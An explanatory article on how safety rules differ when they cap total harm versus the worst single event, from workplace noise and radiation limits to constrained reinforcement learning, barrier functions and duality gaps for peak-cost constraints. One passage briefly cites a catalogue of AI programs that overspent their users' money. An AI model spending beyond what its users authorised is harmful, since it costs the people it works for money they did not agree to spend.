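# Limits on total harm and limits on the worst single event in constrained control and safety cases

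## What is the difference between limiting total harm and limiting the worst event?

A safety limit is a rule about how much harm a system may do, whether the system is a chemical plant, a self-driving car or a computer program that acts on its own. A cumulative limit caps the total harm over a period, while a worst-event limit caps the largest single harm in that period but not the total. In many everyday cases a system passes both or fails both, but it can pass either one comfortably and fail the other badly, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which one they mean.

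Many existing rules limit both total harm and the worst single event. The US rule on workplace noise, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational noise exposure*, limits each worker's total daily exposure. Eight hours at 90 decibels reaches the limit, as do four hours at 95 or two hours at 100. For a mixed day, the employer adds fractions of the limit, so four hours at 90 and one hour at 100 reach it together because each uses half. The rule also sets a separate ceiling of 140 decibels on the peak of any impact noise. The daily limit alone would do little to restrict brief bangs. The rule's dose table counts a little under two minutes at 130 decibels as a full day's exposure, so a bang lasting a tenth of a second at that level uses less than a thousandth of the daily limit.

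Insurers make the same distinction, though they limit their own payments rather than the harm. ProAssurance's guide for policyholders, *The Difference* (2024), defines the incident limit as the most an insurer will pay for one covered incident and the aggregate limit as the most it will pay for all claims in the policy period. An aggregate limit applies regardless of the number of separate occurrences, according to the State of Oregon's *Insurance Terminology*, and each payment leaves less for later losses.

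### Total, maximum and count

Call one occurrence of harm an event, and call its size, in deaths or money or some other unit, its severity. Fix a horizon, meaning a period, a number of uses or a length of run. Suppose that $N$ events happen within it, with severities $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N$. Then the total harm $S$ and the worst event $M$ are

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N, \qquad M = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N).$$

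A cumulative limit caps $S$ and a worst-event limit caps $M$. A count limit caps $N$, usually the number of events of some stated kind. As long as no severity is negative, one line ties the three numbers together:

$$M \le S \le N \cdot M.$$

The left inequality holds because the worst event is part of the sum, and the other events can only add to it. The right inequality holds because none of the $N$ events is larger than $M$.

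Severities must not be negative, because otherwise a system could earn credit for harm it prevented. A disaster of 80 followed by credits worth 80 would then leave a total of zero, and the total would no longer indicate how bad the worst event was. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out by keeping every cost between 0 and 1, and they note that their proofs depend on costs not being negative.

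A count limit is a cumulative limit in which every event has the same weight. For example, the European Union (2024) allows the hourly level of nitrogen dioxide to exceed 200 micrograms per cubic metre no more than three times in a calendar year, and separately caps the yearly average at 20. An hour at 201 and an hour at 2,000 each use up one of the three exceptions, although the worse hour raises the yearly average more.

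A limit on the number of events above a given size becomes a limit on the worst event when the number allowed is zero, because "no event larger than 10" and "the number of events larger than 10 is zero" are the same requirement. *FISAR* (2020), a paper on machine learning under safety constraints, uses this conversion for limits that apply at every step. It scores each step 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 if it does not, then requires the sum of the scores to be no more than zero. If the rule allows even one exception, the two limits are no longer equivalent, because that exception can be of any size.

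### Two systems under two caps

Suppose harm over one year is capped at 100 units in total and 10 units for any single event. System A has 300 incidents of severity 0.5, and System B has one incident of severity 80.

| | Count $N$ | Worst event $M$ | Total $S$ | Total cap of 100 | Event cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | Fails | Passes |
| System B | 1 | 80 | 80 | Passes | Fails |

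System A exceeds the total cap by half, but its worst incident is only a twentieth of the event cap. System B's only incident is eight times the event cap, but its yearly total is a fifth below the total cap. The two systems are also at opposite ends of the inequality. System A's incidents are all the same size, so its total equals $N \cdot M$, the most it can be for that worst event. System B has only one incident, so its total equals $M$, the least it can be.

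A total cap also limits the worst event. Since $M \le S$, no event can exceed 100 under a total cap of 100. That cap also allows at most ten events of severity 10, or two of severity 50. But the rule-writer wanted to cap each event at 10. To do that with a total cap alone, the total would have to be lowered to 10, and a system with only 21 incidents of severity 0.5 would then be in breach.

A cap on each event limits the total only if the number of events is also limited. If each event causes harm of at most 10, ten events can bring the total to 100, and a thousand can bring it to 10,000. With at most $N$ events and a cap of $M$ on each, the total cannot exceed $N \cdot M$, so a limit of ten events keeps it to 100. An engineer can use the same arithmetic to divide a total budget into smaller allowances. If a system will cause at most 300 events, a cap of one third on each guarantees a total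 of 100 or less, but it also forbids a year with a single event of 0.5, even though that year's total would be well within the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a less rigid version, in which the allowance for each action depends on how much budget and time remain.

Radiation protection uses both kinds of limit. Under the Government of Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2000), a nuclear energy worker may receive no more than 50 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) in one year and no more than 100 in five years. The yearly limit alone would allow 250 over five years, while the five-year limit alone would allow all 100 in a single year. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the International Commission on Radiological Protection's equivalent recommendation, an average of 20 millisieverts a year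 over five years with no single year above 50.

### Where one event ends

Every limit on the worst event depends on a decision about what counts as one event. A cap on the worst year's radiation dose, for example, treats a year as the unit, although the year's dose is the sum of many smaller exposures. Suppose that one software fault causes eight customers to lose 10 each, and the cap is 10. If the rule counts the fault as one event, the loss is 80 and exceeds the cap. If it counts each customer's loss as an event, there are eight events of 10 and the cap is met. Splitting or merging events changes $M$ and $N$ but never $S$, which is 80 in both cases. This gives cumulative limits a practical advantage, because nobody can meet one by redrawing the boundaries between incidents.

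Researchers in control theory, the study of how to steer systems over time, mostly avoid defining an event by applying the limit to each time step. They call this a peak, maximum, state-wise or instantaneous constraint. It is precise, but an event can last several steps. An accident that does harm of 10 in each of eight steps stays within a per-step cap of 10 but does total harm of 80.

### Four choices in every limit

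A rule-writer therefore has to choose what to measure (the sum, the maximum or a count) and then set a threshold for it. Two more choices are easier to overlook.

One is the horizon, the period a limit covers. If System A's 300 incidents fall evenly across the year, each month has 25 of them and a total harm of 12.5. System A would then meet a cap of 100 per month but exceed a cap of 100 per year. System B's incident of 80 breaks the event cap whether the cap covers the month or the year in which it happens. A longer horizon still gives a severe event more time to happen, so "no event above 10 in a decade" is a stronger promise than the same limit over a week.

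Limits also differ in how they treat chance. Nobody knows in advance how many events a system will cause or how bad they will be, so $S$ and $M$ are uncertain until the horizon ends. A limit can hold on average across many runs, in all but a small stated share of runs, or in every run. Wachi and colleagues review seven common ways of writing a safety limit, which differ largely in how they treat chance and whether they limit the sum or each step. One caps the expected sum of costs, another requires the sum to stay under the cap with probability 1, and others cap the cost at every step, either on average or with certainty.

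A total cap of 100 limits every event to 100 only if the cap holds in every run. If it holds only on average, it limits only the average size of the worst event, and the worst event in a single run can be far larger than 100. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, warns that a theorem about expected behaviour does not guarantee that each actual run will be free of violations.

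### Controlled systems, policies, constraints and safety cases

Research on these limits deals with controlled systems, which someone or something steers step by step, such as a car, a power grid or a course of drug treatment. At each step the system is in some state, the controller picks an action, and the state changes. The rule for picking actions is called the policy. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines it as a mapping from the current state to the probability of each possible action. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy by trial and error, keeping what brings in the most reward, a numerical score for doing the task well.

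A constraint is a condition that the policy must meet while maximizing reward. A penalty, by contrast, only lowers the score, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the policy must keep its expected total cost under a budget.

Some harms are naturally measured as a total. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The limit applies to the energy used over the whole trip, so one steep hill does not matter if the rest of the road is flat. Other harms can come from a single event. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that in robotics, exceeding a motor's torque limit even once can permanently damage the hardware, no matter how gently the motor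 ran before.

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) have the second kind of harm in mind when they compare two runs in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. One has small costs at most steps and a single severe violation, while the other never exceeds a moderate cost at any step. They consider the first much more dangerous, however small its total cost. This is surely right for a motor or a collision but would be wrong for the battery, so the form of the constraint has to depend on how the harm occurs.

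The choice of limit also shapes what the policy does. Learning methods search for reward wherever the constraint allows. If a shortcut earns a high reward but causes 80 units of harm in a single event, a total cap of 100 still permits it, and a policy like System B is a valid solution to the problem as written. An event cap of 10 rules out the shortcut, but a policy that collects a little reward from each of 300 small harms is now acceptable.

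A constraint is a condition on behaviour, and a safety case is one way to show that a system meets it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace and car makers also use them, and more recently Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks for advanced AI. "Acceptably safe" needs a definition before anyone can argue for it. Even a sound case that System B's yearly harm stays under 100 would not support the claim that no single incident exceeds 10.

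### Why rare severe events make the choice matter

If all events are about the same size, the choice of limit hardly matters. When every incident has severity 0.5, the total is half the count, so a cap on one can replace a cap on the other. The choice matters more as severities vary more. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of AI programs that overspent their users' money, lists 63 confirmed incidents. One of them, of about 2,150 US dollars, dominates the monetary total, a fact that can't be inferred from the count.

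A cap on total harm does less to limit the worst event when large events are rare, because most of the cap goes unused in ordinary years. If a system has ten incidents in a typical year, each causing 0.5 units of harm, its total is 5. Under an annual cap of 100, it could also have a single event of 95 units, 190 times as large as any of those incidents, and still comply.

The record is also poor evidence about such an event. Suppose each use of a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident of severity 80. A developer who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no such incident, and will then measure zero for both the total and the maximum. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends dedicated testing for this reason, such as searching through simulated disturbances for the ones that cause a failure. System B needs such testing because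 it can go from a clean record to a harm of 80 in one incident. System A's harm builds up half a unit at a time, so even without such testing, anyone keeping count can see the total approaching the cap well before incident number 201 breaks it.

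## How does constrained control write each limit?

Constrained control replaces the list of harmful events with a list of costs, one for each time step. At step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$, and incurs a cost $c_t$, which is zero if the step does no harm. A run has $H+1$ steps, numbered 0 to $H$. For example, a four-step run with costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 has a total cost of 1.7 and a maximum cost of 0.9.

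Researchers usually discount later steps by multiplying the reward or cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. This keeps the sum finite even if a run never ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four costs above count as 0.2, 0.45, 0.081 and 0.656, and their total falls from 1.7 to 1.39. Discounting makes less sense for harm than for rewards, where it is a natural way to prefer earlier ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, an injury at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same injury at step 0.

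### A cap on the expected total

The constrained Markov decision process puts its limit on the discounted total cost, averaged over runs:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $d$ is the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by probability. Wachi and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

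A cap on expected total cost is easy to build into existing methods because cost has the same form as reward. A program that can estimate future reward can estimate future cost in the same way, and it can combine the two into a single score. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists more than twenty methods for a cap on the expected total, but only four for a cap on the expected cost of each step.

### A cap at every step

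A per-step limit applies to each cost separately:

$$c_t \le w \quad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, H.$$

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines the limit as a hard cap on every step of every run. In one of its examples, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface.

Control engineers often describe the same limit as staying inside a safe set, the set of states in which the cost is at most $w$. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, call a system safe if it never leaves the set after starting inside it. For example, to keep two robots from colliding, an engineer can define the safe set as all positions in which the robots are more than a minimum distance apart.

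A controller needs to look beyond the current state to stay inside such a set. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, its cost is still zero because it has not hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash.

Reachability analysis deals with this by working out the worst cost still to come from each state:

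$$F(s_t) = \max(c_t, c_{t+1}, \dots, c_H).$$

For the car at 30 metres, $F$ is already the cost of a crash, whatever the driver does. The controller therefore has to avoid every state from which even the best policy leads to an $F$ above $w$. The resulting safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the car can still stop.

A control barrier function is another way to look ahead. It gives each state a safety margin $h(s)$, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, $h$ could be the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. The controller may then choose only actions that satisfy

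$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\eta = 0.2$ and the margin is 20 metres, the margin must be at least 16 after the next step and at least 12.8 after the one after that. It can shrink towards zero but never drop below it. The car can approach quickly while it has plenty of room, and it has to slow down as the margin runs out.

Zhao, He and colleagues describe a method in which a learned policy proposes an action and a filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies this condition. The filter needs a model of how the system moves to predict the next state. The method assumes that engineers know the main part of that model, and it learns the rest from data. If the uncertainty estimate for the learned part is wrong, the guarantee fails.

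### How one extra number turns each limit into the other

A total adds up the costs from every step, while a maximum changes only when a larger cost occurs. But a controller that tracks one more number can treat a maximum as a total, or a total as a per-step limit. The table shows both conversions for the four example costs, with no discounting and a total budget of 2.0.

| Step | Cost | Largest cost so far, before this step | Increase in the largest cost | Budget left after this step |
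|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

To turn the maximum into a sum, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep a running maximum $M_t$, the largest cost before step $t$. Each step is then charged only for the amount by which it raises that maximum:

$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t.$$

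With $M_0 = 0$, the increases in the example are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, which is the largest cost in the run. A cap on the sum of the increases therefore caps the cost of the worst step.

The state has to include the running maximum $M_t$ because the increase $D_t$ at each step depends on earlier costs. A cost of 0.5 raises the maximum by 0.3 if the largest cost so far was 0.2, but doesn't raise it if the largest was 0.6. Once the state includes $M_t$, methods designed for totals can treat $D_t$ as an ordinary cost.

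The increases must be summed without discounting. Discounted with $\gamma = 0.9$, the four increases would add up to 0.76, which is less than the worst cost of 0.9. Zhao, Chen and colleagues needed new proofs because the earlier theory they built on assumed a discounted sum over an endless run.

At the start of a run, the sum of the increases equals the reachability value $F$. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) still prefer the sum because existing theory can bound how much it will change when a learning program updates its policy. They know of no reachability-based reinforcement learning method with such a bound for the maximum.

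The opposite conversion, from a total to a per-step limit, uses the remaining budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, start with $z_0 = d$ and update it after each step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the update is plain subtraction, so a budget of 2.0 falls to 1.8, then 1.3, 1.2 and 0.3. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the total within $d$ is the same as requiring $c_t \le z_t$ at every step. Costs are never negative, so the remaining budget never increases, and a run that ends within its budget was within it at every step.

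The division by $\gamma$ is there because later harm counts for less, so unspent budget permits more harm as time passes. A cap on a discounted total therefore gives the least protection against a severe event late in a long run. With a budget of 2.0 and a discount factor of 0.99, a system that does no harm for 500 steps could then do harm of about 304 in a single step and still comply.

Even without discounting, a per-step limit set by the remaining budget differs from a fixed cap on the worst event. The first step may use the whole budget of 2.0. At the last step of the example, the remaining budget of 1.2 allows the cost of 0.9, which a fixed cap of 0.5 would forbid. Converting the total budget into a per-step limit does not change which runs are permitted.

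In an ordinary CMDP, the policy chooses an action from the current state alone, so it treats that state the same way whether the run has used none of its budget or nearly all of it. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget, $z_t$, to the state, which lets the policy become more careful as the budget runs low. They also impose a penalty at every step while $z_t$ is below zero. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within the budget in every run, not just on average, if such a policy exists. In practice they use a large finite penalty, which only approximates this guarantee.

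Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to a 2005 control theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski. Their own version changes the simulated environment but not the learning algorithm, so it works with standard reinforcement learning methods. A policy trained on randomly chosen starting budgets can handle a range of budgets later. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adds two ways of adjusting the starting budget during training, so that the system breaks the limit less often while learning.

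The conversion also works for a cap on the average total, but less neatly. Wachi and colleagues require the average cost at each step to be no more than the average remaining budget. The average remaining budget depends on the costs the policy incurred at earlier steps, so nobody can write down the per-step limits before choosing the policy.

### Why a per-step cap limits the total, but not the reverse

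A fixed per-step cap always implies some cap on the total. If no step costs more than $w$, the discounted total cannot be more than

$$w\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^H) = w\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Zhao, Chen and colleagues use this formula to show that every policy that meets their per-step limit $w$ also meets a matching limit on the total. This also holds for average costs, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Without discounting, the limit on the total is $w$ times the number of steps, or 2.0 for four steps capped at 0.5.

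Meeting a total cap does not guarantee meeting a per-step cap, because a total cap does not control how the cost is spread over the steps. The four example costs add up to 1.7, which is within the total cap of 2.0, but the last one is 0.9 and breaks the per-step cap of 0.5. In longer runs, the total cap that corresponds to a given per-step cap is larger, so it allows a larger cost in a single step. Over 1,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, a per-step cap of 0.5 corresponds to a total cap of almost 50, and a policy could incur all of that in the first step.

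Without discounting, a total cap guarantees the per-step limit $w$ only if the cap is no higher than $w$. With discounting, the cap must be no higher than $w\gamma^H$, because harm at the last step counts for only $\gamma^H$ of its size. For the 1,000-step run, that is less than a ten-thousandth of $w$, and almost any policy that did a little harm early on would exceed it.

### Three meanings of a per-step cap

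"No step may cost more than $w$" can mean at least three things once chance is involved. A designer can average the cost of each step over many runs and cap the highest of those averages. The designer can also find the worst step in each run and cap the average of those worst costs. Or the cap can apply to every step in every run. These are increasingly strict:

$$\max_t \mathbb{E}[c_t] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_t c_t\right] \ \le\ \text{the worst cost in any run}.$$

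Suppose that runs last 100 steps, the cap is 10, and an incident is equally likely to happen at any step.

| System | Highest average cost of any step | Average of each run's worst cost | Worst cost in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 9 at every step | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| One incident of 80 in every run | 0.8 | 80 | 80 |
| One incident of 80 in one run out of ten | 0.08 | 8 | 80 |

The second system causes an incident eight times the size of the cap in every run. It still passes the first test easily, because the incident falls on a different step each time and the averages spread it over all 100 steps. It fails the second test, which takes the worst step in each run before averaging. The third system passes both of these tests because its one bad run is averaged with nine harmless ones. It fails only the third test, which applies the cap to every run. The first system passes all three tests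 despite a total cost of 900 per run.

Researchers often use the same name for these different limits. In their survey, Zhao, He and colleagues define a "state-wise" constraint as a cap on the cost of every step of every run. Zhao, Chen and colleagues use the same term for a cap on the average cost of each step. They then treat a cap on the average worst cost as equivalent, though it is stricter. A policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so the mistake doesn't loosen the limit. But anyone who reads "state-wise safety" as a guarantee about every run will expect more than the method provides.

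### What the running maximum achieved in tests

Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested SCPO, their method for limiting the running maximum of the cost, on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They compared it with eight other methods, including TRPO, which has no safety limit, and TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimization), which limit the total cost. The table gives results for two tasks with eight circular danger zones on the ground, where the cost at each step was how far the robot had gone inside the nearest zone.

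| Method | Walking robot: reward | Walking robot: total cost per run | Point robot: reward | Point robot: total cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.65 | 0.327 | 2.58 | 0.541 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.62 | 0.219 | 2.59 | 0.512 |
| CPO | 2.62 | 0.178 | 2.64 | 0.294 |
| SCPO | 2.58 | 0.055 | 2.58 | 0.143 |

SCPO's cost was 69% lower than CPO's for the walking robot and about half of CPO's for the point robot, while its reward was around 2% lower in both. It had the lowest total cost in 12 of the 14 tasks with reported figures. In the other two, both with a drone, the total was lower for a method that corrects each action before the robot takes it. In a separate test, a humanoid robot trained with SCPO took longer routes around the hazards, which gave SCPO the lowest cost per step but a higher total than several other methods.

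The researchers set the limit to zero for every safety method. When costs cannot be negative, a total of zero and a maximum of zero both mean that no step may have any cost, so all the methods formally had to meet the same requirement. SCPO came closer to meeting it, which is a good result for a learning method and suggests that the running maximum is a better signal to learn from when the target is zero. The results do not show that a worst-event limit permits safer behaviour than a total limit. A test with limits above zero would be needed to show how the two kinds of limit differ in what they allow.

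The comparison also omits the cost of the worst step, reporting only the reward, the total cost per run and the average cost per step. The researchers plot the maximum cost for SCPO on two tasks but not for the other methods, so the size of SCPO's advantage in limiting that maximum is unknown. Each reported value is an average of only two training runs.

The running maximum is hard to learn in practice because it stops increasing after the worst step of a run, so most of the increases the program learns from are zero. Zhao, Chen and colleagues discarded enough of the zeros to balance the data. When they kept all the zeros in a drone task, the drone earned less reward and its costs did not fall as close to zero.

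SCPO guarantees only the average worst cost, so some runs can still go over the limit. Its creators advise adding a separate safety monitor before anyone uses it where safety is critical. In their 2024 paper, Zhao, Li and colleagues warn that violations may remain fairly frequent if the worst costs have a long tail, meaning that a few runs are far worse than the rest. Their new method therefore also limits how much the worst cost varies between runs:

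$$\text{average worst cost} + k \times \text{variance of the worst cost} \le w.$$

A larger $k$ gives more confidence that a run will stay under $w$. Suppose the average worst cost is 0.2 and its variance is 0.04, and no policy has a smaller variance. With $k = 10$, the left side is 0.6, and the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of runs stay at or below 0.6. To guarantee 99% of runs, $k$ has to be 50, and the left side rises to 2.2. The bound is loose because it has to hold for any distribution with that average and variance.

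This is closer to a cap on every run, but it is still a statement about probability. Zhao, Chen and colleagues consider a hard cap throughout training impossible without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. Engineers can aim for a hard cap with the barrier function filter because they give it much of that knowledge at the start.

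## Why is a worst-event limit harder to optimise for?

A policy's expected total harm depends only on how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. The expected harm of its worst step also depends on how those actions are spread over runs. For example, ten equally harmful steps give the same average total whether they all fall in one run or are spread over ten, but the average worst step is higher when they are spread out. Most methods for constrained control rely on the average frequencies, so they can fail under a worst-event limit even in a tiny problem.

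Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give an example of a system with two actions. Stopping gives a reward of 4 at zero cost and ends the run. Continuing gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and returns the system to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.4. A policy that always continues earns a total discounted reward of 8 + 7.2 + 6.48 + … = 80, at a total discounted cost of 5.

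### Why a cap on the total is a linear problem

The occupancy measure of a policy lists how many times, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. In the example it has two entries, $x_s$ for stopping and $x_c$ for continuing. The expected reward is $4x_s + 8x_c$ and the expected total cost is $0.5x_c$. Both are linear because each visit adds a fixed amount, regardless of what else happens in the run.

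The entries have to be consistent with how the system moves. Every run starts with one visit to the choice, and each decision to continue leads to another visit one step later, which counts for 0.9 as much. Every visit ends in one of the two actions, so

$$x_s + x_c = 1 + 0.9\,x_c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_s = 1 - 0.1\,x_c.$$

The course notes *Linear programming formulation* extend this to any finite system. The visits under every policy satisfy equations of this kind, even if the policy remembers the past or chooses at random. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy the equations are the visits under some policy that looks only at the current state. In each state, that policy chooses an action with probability equal to the visits for that action divided by the total visits to the state.

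A designer can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies. Maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In this example, the reward is $4 + 7.6x_c$, and the cap $0.5x_c \le 0.4$ limits discounted visits to the continue action to 0.8, so the best reward is $4 + 7.6 \times 0.8 = 10.08$. Since $x_s$ is then 0.92, the policy continues with probability 0.8/1.72, or about 46.5%, each time it has the choice.

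Another policy does equally well by flipping one weighted coin at the start. In 8% of runs it always continues, and in the other 92% it stops at once. Its average reward is $0.08 \times 80 + 0.92 \times 4 = 10.08$ and its average total cost is $0.08 \times 5 = 0.4$. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total reward Markov decision processes* (2012) gives an algorithm for this conversion in finite discounted systems, which writes a policy's occupancy measure as a weighted average of the occupancy measures of finitely many deterministic policies.

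### Prices and the duality gap

Learning programs rarely solve the linear program directly, because they do not know how the system moves or because it has too many states. They usually put a price on the cost instead. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the program maximizes

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,(\text{cost} - 0.4),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price. For a fixed price, this is an ordinary reward-maximization problem with no constraint.

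For any nonnegative multiplier, the best score is at least as high as the best reward under the cap, because a policy that meets the cap has a harm of 0.4 or less and the multiplier term never lowers its score below its reward. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the best reward under the cap. Finding the multiplier with the lowest bound is called the dual problem, and the duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the best reward a policy can earn within the cap.

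For the cap on total harm, a Lagrange multiplier of 15.2 gives the lowest upper bound on reward. The score is then $4 + 7.6x_c - 15.2(0.5x_c - 0.4)$, which equals 10.08 for every $x_c$. The best reward under the cap is also 10.08, so the duality gap is zero.

*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman) proved that the two linear programs have no duality gap under suitable conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved the same for systems with continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The proof takes two policies that are optimal under different limits. The average of their occupancy measures belongs to a third policy, whose reward and harm are the averages of theirs. The best reward under an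 in-between limit therefore never falls below the straight line joining the two, which is why a penalty per unit of harm can find the optimum. The paper also shows that the gap stays small for neural networks that can closely imitate any policy.

Even when the gap is zero, the right price is not enough on its own. At a price of 15.2, every policy scores 10.08, including the one that always continues and incurs a cost of 5. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on this theory, warns against fixing the best price and then solving the unconstrained problem. The program has to adjust the price and the policy together. In the post's simulation, the policy settled down when it changed more slowly than the price. When it changed faster than the price, as it does in most of the published methods the post discusses, it kept swinging between extremes.

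### The same visits, a different worst step

The two policies that earn 10.08 have identical occupancy measures, but their worst steps differ. A run's peak, the largest cost of any step, is 0.5 if the system ever continues and 0 if it stops immediately.

| Policy | Discounted continues | Discounted stops | Reward | Total cost | Expected peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with probability 46.5% at each step | 0.8 | 0.92 | 10.08 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
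| Always continues in 8% of runs, stops at once in the rest | 0.8 | 0.92 | 10.08 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The expected peak can be either 0.23 or 0.04 for the same occupancy measure. It is therefore not a function of that measure, so the linear program above cannot express a cap on it.

Now suppose the cap of 0.4 applies to the expected peak. Let $p$ be the probability of stopping at each step. A run ever continues only if it continues at the first step, so the expected peak is $0.5(1-p)$, and $p$ must be at least 0.2. The expected reward $R$ satisfies

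$$R = 4p + (1-p)(8 + 0.9R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p}.$$

It falls as $p$ rises, so the best choice is $p = 0.2$, with a reward of $7.2/0.28$, or about 25.7.

Randomizing once at the start earns far more reward than randomizing at every step. If 80% of runs always continue and 20% stop at once, the expected peak is again 0.4, but the reward is $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 4 = 64.8$. Once a run has continued, its peak is already 0.5 and continuing again cannot raise it. The policy that randomizes at every step still has a 20% chance of stopping at each later step, which loses reward without lowering the peak.

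If the peak must stay within 0.4 in every run, the system may never continue, and the best reward is 4.

| Cap of 0.4 on | Best reward, randomizing at each step | Best reward, one coin flip at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 10.08 | 10.08 |
| Expected peak | 25.7 | 64.8 |
| Peak in every run | 4 | 4 |

### Where the gap comes from

Penalising the expected peak fails to select the best policy within the cap if the policy has to choose from the current state alone. Suppose a policy's score is its reward minus $\nu$ times the difference between its expected peak and the cap of 0.4. Always continuing then scores $80 - 0.1\nu$, and stopping at once scores $4 + 0.4\nu$. The two are equal at $\nu = 152$, where both score 64.8, and at any other penalty one of them scores more. The best policy within the cap, with $p = 0.2$, has an expected peak of exactly 0.4, so it scores its plain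 reward of 25.7 at every penalty and never has the highest score.

A learning program that enforces the cap by adjusting a penalty will never settle on the best policy within the cap, which stops with probability $p = 0.2$. The program always continues if the penalty is below 152, which breaks the cap, and always stops if it is above 152, which earns only 4. An in-between policy never has the highest score because the reward curve sags between these extremes, from 80 at $p = 0$ to 25.7 at $p = 0.2$ and 4 at $p = 1$. The lowest upper bound on reward that any penalty gives is 64.8, so the duality gap between this bound and the best reward within the cap is about 39.1.

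Mukhopadhyay and colleagues published this result in July 2026 as the first proof that a peak-cost constraint can have a gap. They minimize negative reward, $J$, so the penalized objective should be $J + \nu(V - b)$, where $V$ is the expected peak, $b$ is the cap and $\nu$ is the penalty multiplier. Their printed proof subtracts the penalty and gets $\nu = -152$, but $\nu$ cannot be negative. Correcting the sign gives $\nu = 152$ and leaves the bound at −64.8, compared with a true optimum of −25.7.

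They attribute the gap to the peak's awkward dependence on the occupancy measure. That is right for the policies they consider, but the gap arises because they consider only those policies. The single coin flip earns exactly the bound of 64.8, so allowing it closes the gap. Mixing two policies at the start averages their expected peaks as well as their rewards, so the argument of Paternain and colleagues works as before. A policy with the running maximum in its state can also earn 64.8, by stopping with probability 20% at the first step and never afterwards.

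Restricting the policies can also open a gap between the best reward and the lowest bound under a cap on total cost. If the system must pick one action and stick to it, the best reward within the total cap of 0.4 is 4, while the lowest bound is still 10.08. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that the usual proof of a zero gap fails for policies that never randomize, because the average of two such policies' occupancy measures may not be the occupancy measure of another such policy. It therefore uses a different argument to show that the gap is zero for the continuous problems it studies.

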